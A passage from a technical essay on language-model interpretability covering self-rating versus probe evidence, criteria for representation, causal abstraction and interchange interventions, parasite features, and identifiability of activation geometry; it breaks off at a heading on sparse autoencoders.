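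Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the average probe scores fell. Averages can mislead on an ordinal scale, so this does not prove that the rating and the probe measure different things. But if both were increasing functions of the same quantity, they would rank individual moments in the conversations identically, and an explained variance of 2% makes that unlikely.

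The ratings were not specific to the concept in the question either. In only 9 of the 32 combinations was a rating more closely associated with its own concept's probe than with any of the other three, about the 8 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for wellbeing. Larger models' ratings were no more specific.

The ratings depend on these directions to some extent. Steering along a concept's direction moved its rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi also steered along 20 random directions of the same length, and the concept's direction had a larger effect than any of them in four of eight cases.

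The probes have better support than the ratings. The researchers told a model to respond at one of two extremes, for example in the happiest or the saddest way possible. On average, responses at the high extreme (here, the happiest) scored higher than those at the low extreme in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. This justifies using the scores to tell one extreme from the other, and perhaps to rank responses in between, but it doesn't show whether equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in the quality being measured.

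It is doubtful that the ratings measure the named state even on an ordinal scale. Martorell and Bianchi also computed each rating as an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This assumes that the digits are equally spaced. A model certain to answer 5 gets the same rating as one equally likely to answer 1 or 9. Replacing the digit 9 with 20 would keep the digits in order, but the second model's rating would rise to 10.5 while the first stayed at 5.

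## What would show that the model uses the concept?

A probe shows what a researcher can read from an activation, but the model's later layers may use different information from that activation, or none. GPT-2's activations represent the weekdays in a circle, yet the model gets most weekday arithmetic problems wrong. To explain a model's behaviour by saying that it represents a concept, we need evidence that the later layers depend on the structure the probe found.

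### Mappings that do some work

Gallistel and King (2009), in *Memory and the Computational Brain*, include this requirement in their definition of a representation as a *functioning homomorphism*, a structure-preserving mapping from the world to states of the brain that the brain itself uses to produce behaviour. For example, the desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs straight home, which it can do by keeping a running total of its movements. If it walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north, the total is (3, 4), and the way home is (−3, −4), a straight run of 5 metres. Making one walk after another corresponds to adding vectors, just as joining rods end to end corresponds to adding lengths.

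The mapping is a functioning one because the ant steers by the total. If experimenters pick up an ant as it sets off for home and move it, it still runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from where they picked it up. This shows that the ant uses the total and that the total can be wrong.

Swoyer, Shea and Artiga have developed related accounts of *structural representation*. Swoyer emphasises that such a mapping lets us reason about one thing by working on another, as when we plan a journey on a map. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea counts an internal relation only if the system's own processing is sensitive to it. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, different cells respond to different places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. The rat can use these links to plan a route. But the physical distances between the cells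 would represent nothing unless the rat's processing depended on them, even if they happened to match the distances between places. Shea's condition is stronger than our earlier requirement that a network's later layers *could* compute the relation, because the layers must actually respond to it.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that suggests a language model can exploit structure in this way. They gave the model 60 examples that paired the numerical code of a colour with its name, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colours, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, and the figure was 36%. Shuffling the pairs at random destroyed those relations,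 and the figure fell to 13%.

Yetman argues that no behaviour can prove that a system has a representation. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map, or may have taken every right turn. To find out which, we have to look inside the system and change something.

### Harding's criteria and Yetman's reply

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

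A successful probe is enough for the first criterion. For the second, Harding proposes an *ablation* test, which changes an activation so that probes become less certain about one property while their predictions about other properties stay nearly the same. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information about that property. Suppose that BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". We then ablate the information about which nouns are singular, and the difference disappears. This suggests that BERT was using the number of the nouns, unless we also disrupted the information about which noun is the subject, which alone could explain the result.

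Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a property, Harding requires the change to affect every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. No experiment can check all such probes or control for all other properties. Harding accepts this limit and treats representation as a matter of degree. In practice, researchers can train several probes and compare the change with random changes of the same size.

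Iterative null-space projection, a popular method, shows how hard the test is to meet. It fits a linear probe, removes the part of the activation that the probe reads, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so the later layers may be able to as well. The method can also damage other information. For example, the elephant's activation of (7, 3) gives a size reading of 4 with the weights (1, −1) and a danger reading of 3 with the weights (0, 1). Removing the part that the size probe reads changes the activation to (5, 5), which lowers the size reading to 0, as intended, but also raises the danger reading to 5.

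The ablation test can also mislead us when an activation misrepresents a property, because blurring the incorrect information may improve the output. We would then conclude that the model wasn't using the information, even though using it caused the mistake. A better test would check whether the output changes as we would predict from the information, for better or worse.

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the activation. Suppose that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We change the activation so that the probes' predictions for the word shift towards "noun" and their other predictions stay the same. If BERT's classification of the sentence improves, the original activation misrepresented the word.

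Yetman replaces these criteria with four jointly sufficient conditions. An internal state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions leave out two parts of Harding's account, misrepresentation and the link to a particular task.

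Yetman argues against the misrepresentation criterion on the grounds that a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver who always lines up a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them. But Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and the highway map meets it because it is wrong about all the other streets. Harding has the better argument, because without the criterion we can't distinguish a size direction that is wrong about ants from one that merely correlates poorly with size. The examples do count against Harding's *test*, since correcting a representation may not improve the output if the rest of the system misuses it.

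Yetman has the better argument about tasks. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and we would miss this if we said only that it represents the city for one trip. Similarly, if a model represents the size of animals, this should help us predict its answers about which animal is larger, which would fit in a shoebox and which could see over a fence. But "robust" behaviour is also relative to some range of situations, as Yetman concedes, so researchers should state that range and test more than one task within it.

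Yetman's condition on exploitability is also harder to verify than he suggests. He argues that if a simple probe can decode some information, the target network can exploit it, because a large network could learn whatever a small linear one can. But the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights. The probe's success shows that later layers could have learned to read the information, but the ones the network actually has may not have learned to do so.

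### Swapping parts of activations

To predict how the output should change, we need a hypothesis about what the model computes. *Causal abstraction* makes such hypotheses precise. We propose a simple algorithm and a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's. The algorithm abstracts the network if intervening on the network and then applying the mapping gives the same result as applying the mapping first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. This is another kind of homomorphism, in which interventions take the place of joining rods, where joining and then measuring gave the same result as measuring and then adding.

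Suppose the algorithm takes three numbers x, y and z, computes s = x + y, and outputs s × z. The first input, the base, is 1, 2, 4, so s is 3 and the output is 12. The second input, the source, is 2, 3, 1, so s is 5 and the output is 5. An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on the base but takes the value of s from the source, so the output is 5 × 4 = 20.

Suppose a network's activation has two entries, h₁ = s + z and h₂ = s − z, and its last layer computes (h₁² − h₂²)/4. This always equals s × z, so the network gives the right answers. The base has the activation (7, −1) and the source has (6, 4). If we copy the first entry from the source into the base, we get (6, −1) and an output of 8.75. If we copy the second entry, we get (7, 4) and an output of 8.25. Neither output is 20, the product of the source's s (5) and the base's z (4), because neither entry holds s on its own.

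An *alignment map* solves this by rewriting the activation in other coordinates. If we use half the sum of the two entries and half their difference, the base becomes (3, 4) and the source becomes (5, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (5, 4), which translates back to the activation (9, 1). The output is then (81 − 1)/4 = 20, as the algorithm predicts.

*Distributed alignment search*, developed by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, looks for such a map automatically. The researcher chooses how many coordinates stand for each variable and starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space. The method then makes many swaps and, without changing the network, adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The usual measure of success is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs after which the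 network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

This score is easy to overrate. When the base and the source have the same value of s, the right output doesn't change, so a swap that does nothing will succeed. If half the test pairs are like this, a direction that has no effect on the output scores 50% on any network that solves the task. The search also trains the map to make the swaps work, so a high score may come more from the map than from the network.

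Harding points out that even simple swaps, which copy a whole activation from one input to another, rely on the assumption that the source activation represents its own input correctly. A swap therefore shows what happens when an activation resembles one from another input, which may differ from what would happen if the model had represented the present input correctly.

### Checking every step

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a set of axioms that require more than successful swaps. An interpretation must divide into steps that match stages of the network, and it must include translations in both directions between activations and the algorithm's variables.

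Two of the axioms compare values. If we run the network up to any stage, the translated result should match what the algorithm has computed by the corresponding step. Each stage alone should also do what its step in the algorithm does. Two others concern replacement. If we compute a step with the algorithm, translate the result back into an activation and insert it into the network, the final output should stay the same. The output should also stay the same if the algorithm replaces all the stages up to that point. The axioms need to hold only approximately.

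The team applied the axioms to a small transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula is a list of two-part conditions, such as "p or q" and "not p or q". Both of these are true if q is true, but adding "p or not q" and "not p or not q" makes the list impossible to satisfy. The team concluded that the network first parses the formula into its conditions and then tries the possible combinations of truth values. They found evidence that this interpretation meets the axioms.

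The replacement axioms fix a problem with the swapping test. When we copy a coordinate from another input, we may copy other information along with the variable we care about. An activation built from the algorithm's variables contains only the information the algorithm specifies. However, this method needs a complete algorithm for the task, which researchers can write for small logic problems but not for most of what a language model does.

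### When the map can do anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any one-to-one map, then any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
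- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses a single real number to identify a whole input, so the map can give input 1 the coordinates (1, 1) and input 2 the coordinates (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from input 2 into input 1 gives (2, 1), which no actual input has. We can map this new pair to any unused activation, so we choose one that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. An unused activation is always available because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many possible activations. The resulting map is in effect a table of the right answers, like the relations that Newman defined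 by listing pairs.

The theorem covers only interventions that use values real inputs can produce, but researchers rarely test others. It also leaves open whether anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia, a family of small open language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm checks whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and then outputs the recipient's name.

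The non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. Since these models can't solve the task, this result goes beyond the theorem. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

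In another experiment, the team trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, with equal vectors in both pairs or unequal vectors in both. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests the variables were harder to find there. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared, and even a network with random weights scored above 80%.

A simple check would have exposed the random models. If we replace a coordinate's value with the value from the same input, nothing changes, so the model gives its ordinary output. This swap therefore fails on every input the model already gets wrong, and a model that can't do the task gets many inputs wrong. Swaps between different inputs can still score perfectly, so we should always check that the algorithm also predicts the model's ordinary behaviour. This check doesn't help when the model does solve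 the task but we have proposed the wrong algorithm for it.

Testing the map on less familiar inputs is a stronger defence. The map failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting and does not guarantee that a map will generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who defend causal abstraction as an account of what it is for a system to carry out a computation, also treat generalisation as central.

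The obvious alternative, allowing only linear maps, misses any variable that the network encodes non-linearly. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and it repeats the older dispute about how complex a probe should be. The linear maps followed the Pythia model's own progress more closely, which makes them seem more trustworthy. But they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may have contributed to the score.

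### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can create the appearance of a variable that the network doesn't use. They start with a thought experiment in which they add a neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but nothing in the model reads it, so the model behaves exactly as before.

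A version of this example uses two numbers. The first, n, stands for the verb's grammatical number, and the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. The second, g, is the gender neuron, which the model doesn't use. A sentence about a man has n = −1 and g = −1, and one about a woman has n = −1 and g = 1, so the model writes "is" in both cases. An absurd hypothesis would be that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

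We choose an alignment map with the coordinates u = g and v = n − g. The man becomes (−1, 0) and the woman becomes (1, −2). If we copy u from the woman to the man, we get (1, 0). Then n = u + v = 1, so the model writes "are", as the hypothesis predicts. Copying u from the man to the woman gives n = −3, so the model writes "is", also as predicted. Gender appears to control the verb, although no part of the model reads gender.

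The trick works because a linear map can read from one direction and write along another. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, which limits the effect but doesn't rule it out. If we use the direction halfway between n and g, the swap raises the man's n only from −1 to 0, which is the borderline. If the values of g were −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, n would rise to 1 and the model would write "are".

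Sutter and colleagues define a *parasite feature* as a combination of two directions that operate independently in the model, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. They admit that this independence is hard to define for a neural network. They suggest that one sign of it is that the properties are unrelated in the training data, and another is that moving along the first direction doesn't affect where the output changes along the second.

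They also prove when a linear map can join two such directions. Roughly, the two groups of inputs must be compact and far enough apart that one multiplier can push every swap between groups across the output boundary, but no swap within a group. Swaps within a group then leave the output unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the original output was right. The proof needs this condition, but the theorem leaves it out. In our example, swapping one woman's coordinate with another's leaves the verb as "is", where the hypothesis predicts "are". So the gender hypothesis fails the same simple check as the random models, because it doesn't predict what the model ordinarily does.

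The effect can be strong in real models. The maps in the experiments consisted of a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. In Qwen2 1.5B, at the best layer, swapping the subject's gender typically multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the plain rotation had a slightly larger effect, about 13 against 12. Genuine agreement in number between subjects and verbs gave a factor of about 74 in Pythia 1B, so the parasites were weaker than a real feature but still substantial.

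Testing on new words does not always help either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team made the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that replacing a food word's coordinate with an entertainment word's made "positive" more likely. On nouns and adjectives the map had not been trained on, the swaps multiplied the target label's probability relative to the other label by 37.

Two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because the hypothesis is plausible and the model, Llama 3.1 8B, gets over 99% of the sums right. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91, with a 1 carried to the tens. Adding 18 and 11 involves no carry. If the model has a carry variable and we copy its value from the second sum to the first, the first answer should fall from 91 to 81. An interpretability benchmark had proposed such a variable, but researchers couldn't find it in the model with rotations. With the slightly more flexible maps,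 the swaps worked.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every one of these numbers. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 when there is a carry, so success with 10 is no evidence that the model's own carry works this way. Like the control tasks for probes, this test shows how well the method can do when the model lacks the mechanism being tested for.

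Two other results support this conclusion. In the plane that the map found, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the model's answer changed along the other. For genuine verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the region that produced their own outputs. Removing the plane reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This second result is only suggestive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may also have a carry variable in a non-linear form that these maps can't find.

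### The dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues had described a similar problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). A direction can combine a disconnected part, which differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which affects the output but doesn't normally differ between inputs. Swapping values between inputs along the combined direction can then change the output, because the difference in the disconnected part activates the dormant part. They called this an *interpretability illusion* because the swap makes the direction look like part of the model's normal mechanism.

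Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also have a part that later layers don't use. For example, suppose one layer writes an animal's size s into two neurons, as (s, s), and the next layer reads only the first. The model stores size along the direction (1, 1), and swapping the activations' component along that direction between two inputs transfers the size correctly, even though the second neuron has no effect.

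A direction isn't illusory just because later layers ignore part of it. We can test whether it is illusory by repeating the swap with only the part that later layers read. In the size example, copying the first neuron alone changes the size. In the gender example, later layers read only n, which is the same for the man and the woman, so copying it alone changes nothing.

This test won't detect every parasite feature. In a real language model, the direction for gender isn't inert, because the model uses it to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction needn't be dormant either, since ordinary sentences with plural subjects may activate it. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features. A swap can produce a normal-looking activation, along directions the model regularly uses, and still connect two things the model keeps separate.

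### What a test of use would need

Suppose we want to know whether a language model uses size to compare animals. Our hypothesis is that it retrieves the size of each animal and names the larger one. We first need to check that this hypothesis predicts the model's answers when we don't change its activations. If it does, we can fit an alignment map on some of the animals, with a single coordinate for size, and test the map on the others.

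We then replace the cat's coordinate with the horse's. The model's answers should now make the cat larger than a sheep but smaller than an elephant. Comparing the altered cat with many animals tests whether the model uses the whole order, not just a division into big and small. We count successes only among comparisons whose answers should change. The model should also answer no when asked whether the cat would fit in a shoebox, a question we didn't use when fitting the map, and it should still answer yes when asked whether cats purr.

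Next, we need to test the same method on false hypotheses. We could fit one map to make the size coordinate control whether an animal lays eggs, and another to make the number of letters in an animal's name control its size. If these work about as well as the original, the original result shows only how flexible the maps are. We should also replace the size coordinate with its average over all the animals. If the model uses the coordinate, this should harm its size comparisons more than changing a random direction does, and more than it harms answers to unrelated questions. If the size comparisons don't get worse, that would count against the hypothesis, though the model could have a second copy of the information.

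The model's mistakes are another test. Suppose the ant's coordinate is higher than the horse's, and the model answers that an ant is larger than a horse. If lowering the ant's coordinate to its proper place corrects this answer without changing the model's answers about the ant's other properties, the model was relying on the coordinate even where it was wrong. We would then have good reason to say that the model misrepresents the size of ants, rather than that the coordinate correlates imperfectly with size.

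## Which changes of description leave the claim intact?

Even if a language model passes all of these tests, so that changing the cat's size coordinate moves the cat up and down the model's order of animals, we could still describe the same model in other coordinates. For lengths, the uniqueness theorem established that two correct descriptions can differ only in the unit, so we can separate claims about the rods from claims about the numbers. Machine learning researchers prove similar theorems under the name *identifiability*. They start from evidence, such as all of a model's predictions, and work out which internal descriptions fit it equally well.

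### What the predictions leave open

A language model's last step is simple. It has computed an activation f(x) for the text x, and it has a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, or *logit*. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Now take any invertible matrix A, which is a linear change of coordinates that we can undo. Replace every f(x) with Af(x) and every g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Then

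(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = fᵀg = f·g.

Every logit stays the same, so every prediction does too. We can also add one fixed vector b to every g(y). This adds f(x)·b to all the logits for a text, which multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number and leaves the predictions unchanged.

For example, suppose a model with two-dimensional activations adds size along (1, 0) and danger along (0, 1). Let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which sends (a, b) to (a + b, b). Then A⁻ᵀ sends (a, b) to (a, b − a).

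| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direction along which the model adds size | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction along which it adds danger | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activation for an elephant (size 4, danger 3) | (4, 3) | (7, 3) |
| Vector for the token "big" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Vector for the token "dangerous" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Logit of "big" | 4 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Logit of "dangerous" | 3 | 3 |

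The directions for size and danger are at right angles (cosine 0) before the change, and their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, afterward. A researcher studying the first model might call the two concepts unrelated, while one studying the second might call them closely related, even though the models make identical predictions.

A change of coordinates can even alter the order of distances. Suppose that making an animal more dangerous by 1 moves its activation by 1, while making it larger by 1 and less dangerous by 1 moves its activation by 1.41. After the change, the first distance is 1.41 and the second is 1. Which of two animals is more similar to a third can therefore depend on the coordinates.

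### Probe weights and steering vectors

A steering vector changes in the same way as the activations. Adding v to h before the change has the same effect as adding Av to Ah after it. Probe weights change in the same way as the token vectors, because w·h equals (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah). Whether a probe and a steering vector coincide therefore depends on the coordinates. In the original model, we can use (1, 0) both to read size and to raise it. After the change, we read size with (1, −1) and raise it with (1, 0), as in the earlier example of the elephant at (7, 3).

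Researchers nonetheless compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine similarity, or steer with the probe weights themselves. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probe weights into steering vectors that works in every coordinate system is the one that always gives zero.

To see why, consider the probe (1, 0), which uses only the first coordinate. Doubling every activation's second coordinate leaves this probe unchanged, and so does adding the first coordinate to the second. The rule must therefore give the same steering vector before and after either change. But steering vectors change in the same way as activations, so this vector must be one that neither change alters. Doubling the second coordinate alters every vector whose second coordinate isn't zero, and adding the first coordinate to the second alters every vector whose first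 coordinate isn't zero, so the rule can only give (0, 0).

Deleting a direction has the same problem. The usual method subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction. In the original model, deleting danger turns the elephant's (4, 3) into (4, 0), which means size 4 and danger 0. After the change, deleting the part along (1, 1) turns (7, 3) into (2, −2), which means size 4 and danger −2. The two models make identical predictions until we intervene, but what looks like the same intervention affects them differently.

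Saying that a probe and a steering vector have the same direction requires an *inner product*, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The dot product is one such rule, but the predictions give us no reason to prefer it.

### An inner product based on meaning

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose using word meanings to choose an inner product. They treat a concept as something that can vary on its own, and specify it with pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Gender is separable from the choice between English and French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A *causal inner product* is one that puts every pair of causally separable concepts at right angles.

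Suppose the differences between the token vectors in male-female word pairs, such as g("queen") − g("king"), all point the same way. Their shared direction then works as a probe for gender, because its dot product with an activation is proportional to the log-odds of "queen" against "king". A steering vector for gender should change these odds without changing the odds for any separable concept. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product converts the probe into the steering vector. The proof assumes that each concept has enough separable partners to form a basis of the space with it, which means 4,095 partners in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

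In our changed model, one causal inner product of (a, b) and (c, d) is 2ac + ad + bc + bd. With this inner product, the size probe (1, −1) and the danger probe (0, 1) have a product of 0, as required. Its matrix, [[2, 1], [1, 1]], turns the size probe into the size steering vector (1, 0), and the danger probe into (1, 1).

Nobody can list thousands of separable concepts, so Park and colleagues calculate the inner product from the vocabulary. To do this, they assume that a random token's position on one concept is uncorrelated with its position on any separable concept. For instance, knowing that a word is French should be little help in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. We can then use the inverse of the token vectors' covariance matrix as the matrix of the inner product. Cosines calculated this way stay the same under any invertible linear change, because the covariance matrix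 changes along with the vectors.

The assumptions still leave one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for that choice. These numbers act as separate units for the concepts. Changing them keeps separable concepts at right angles but changes other angles. If size and danger both have length 1, "larger and more dangerous" is at right angles to "larger and less dangerous". If danger has length 3 instead, their cosine is (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8.

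Park and colleagues tested this inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For all but one, the word pairs lined up much better than random pairs, and the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles. They also converted the gender probe into a steering vector and added it to the final activation for texts such as "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but had little effect on "King" relative to "king".

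The steering result adds little to the evidence from angles. After the final activation, the model only takes dot products with token vectors, so steering changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by the steering strength times the causal inner product of the gender direction and g("King") − g("king"). If the angle between those two vectors is close to 90 degrees, the effect has to be small.

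The right angles may also arise too easily to be informative, as they did for hierarchies. Using the inverse covariance spreads the token vectors out as evenly as possible, which pushes even unrelated words towards right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that words for joy were nearly at right angles to sadness under this inner product, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. So the causal inner product makes cosines independent of the coordinates, but we don't yet have good evidence that these cosines measure how closely concepts are related.

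### The uniqueness theorem for predictions

We have seen that invertible linear changes preserve a model's predictions. A uniqueness theorem must also show that no other changes do. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, build on such a theorem by Roeder and colleagues. It requires a *diversity condition*, which has two parts for a model with d-dimensional activations. The activations for all possible texts must span all d dimensions. So must the differences g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) between each token's vector and that of some fixed token y₀. If another d-dimensional model, with activations f′ and token vectors g′, makes exactly the same predictions, then there is an invertible matrix M such that

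f(x) = M f′(x) and g₀(y) = M⁻ᵀ g₀′(y)

for every text x and token y.

Because the two models give the same probabilities, they give the same log-odds of y against y₀, so f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y). If we choose d tokens whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent, their d equations determine f(x) as a linear function of f′(x). It is the same function for every text, because the token vectors don't depend on the text. It is also invertible, because the activations f(x) span all d dimensions. The equation for g₀ then follows.

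The diversity condition ensures that the texts and tokens are varied enough for the proof, a role similar to that of solvability in the axioms for length. But the theorem leaves much more freedom than a choice of unit, because M has d² entries, or about 16.8 million when d is 4,096.

If the diversity condition fails, models that make the same predictions can differ even more. Suppose activations have three entries but the third entry of every token vector is 0. The third entry of f(x) then has no effect on the logits, so it could be the square of the number of letters in the text. Marconato and colleagues define a looser equivalence that ignores the parts of the vectors that don't contribute to any logit. The remaining parts must have the same number of dimensions in both models, and invertible linear maps must relate them. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when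 they are equivalent in this sense, even if their activations have different numbers of entries.

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models share. One candidate is parallelism, as when the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects the logits, these differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" after every text. This regularity depends only on the model's output probabilities, so every equivalent model has it. Outside that part of the space, the differences can be parallel in one model but not in another.

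Suppose we append "Is the text written in English?" to a text. A model is *relationally linear* for this question if multiplying the original text's activation by a matrix and adding a constant vector gives the relevant part of the new activation. A linear probe on the original text's activation can then predict the model's odds of "yes" against "no", though the model's answer may be wrong. The paper takes its title from the result that either all equivalent models are relationally linear for a question or none are, provided the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the logits.

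The theorem applies only to a model's final activations, and only when two models make exactly the same predictions for every text. It doesn't establish that models with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same activations up to a linear map. It also doesn't fully explain why researchers often find parallel differences in the whole space, since it doesn't guarantee them without the diversity condition. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this condition may hold in practice, or that the architecture or training method favours some of the equivalent models over others.

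### Which claims survive

These results let us sort common claims by which changes of description leave them intact, just as we used scale types to sort claims about lengths and temperatures.

| Claim | Changes it survives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A linear boundary separates big animals from small ones | Invertible linear maps | The boundary moves with the activations |
| The differences for two word pairs are parallel | Invertible linear maps | Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel |
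| A readout puts the animals in order of size | Invertible linear maps | With adjusted weights, it gives exactly the same numbers |
| The size and danger directions have a cosine of 0 | Rotations only | Shearing or uneven stretching changes angles |
| The size vector has length 5 | Rotations only | Stretching changes lengths |
| This entry is "the" size feature | Neither | A rotation can spread one entry over many |

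"Rotations" here includes reflections. Cosines also survive making everything larger by the same factor, but lengths don't.

Several earlier findings mix claims that hold under different changes of description. The interaction that Houghton and colleagues found for nouns and verbs exists in any coordinates, but its share of 10–25% depends on the coordinates because it compares squared lengths. Singh's items lay in order along a principal component, which is a direction of greatest variance, so only rotations and uniform scaling preserve it.

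If the seven average activations that form the ring of weekdays are linearly independent, some invertible linear map makes all seven days equally far apart, which removes the ring. The evidence that neighbouring days are close together therefore depends on ordinary distance being the right measure.

Fitting a probe can also introduce a dependence on coordinates. Researchers usually penalise large weights, and Yao and colleagues point out that the fitted probe then transforms correctly only under rotations and reflections.

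### Don't trained networks have fixed coordinates?

One objection is that a trained network has particular coordinates, and its layers don't treat all coordinate systems alike. Many networks apply a non-linear function to each entry separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So rotating before ReLU and rotating back afterwards can change the result. We can still reorder the neurons without changing the result, if we restore the order afterwards. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that we can also multiply a neuron's input by a positive number if we divide its output by the same number.

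Normalisation also restricts the possible changes. A common type divides each activation by a multiple of its length. Rotations preserve length, so we can rotate the activations that pass between layers and adjust the surrounding weights to match. The matrix A changes lengths unevenly. It sends (4, 3) and (4, −3), which both have length 5, to (7, 3) and (1, −3), which have lengths 7.6 and 3.2. Normalisation would then shrink the first much more than the second, so the network would no longer compute the same function.

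If the architecture allows only rotations in the main stream of activations between layers, cosines and relative lengths there are properties of the network and not just of how we describe it. That doesn't show that a cosine measures how related two concepts are, because later layers can cancel an overlap between two directions, as the probe (1, −1) did for size and danger.

The objection doesn't help inside an attention head either, where the model computes a query q for one token and a key k for another and uses their dot product. In ordinary attention, we can multiply all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing what the model does. But this can change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to those cosines, so it could discard different tokens under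 two settings of the weights that compute the same function. RoPE, a widely used way of encoding token positions, restricts which matrices we can use but doesn't remove the problem.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular trained network is a fact about that network, but they argue that a more general conclusion requires showing that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. Similarly, the fixed marks on a Celsius thermometer don't make a 20°C day twice as hot as a 10°C day.

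### Sparse autoencoders and "the" feature

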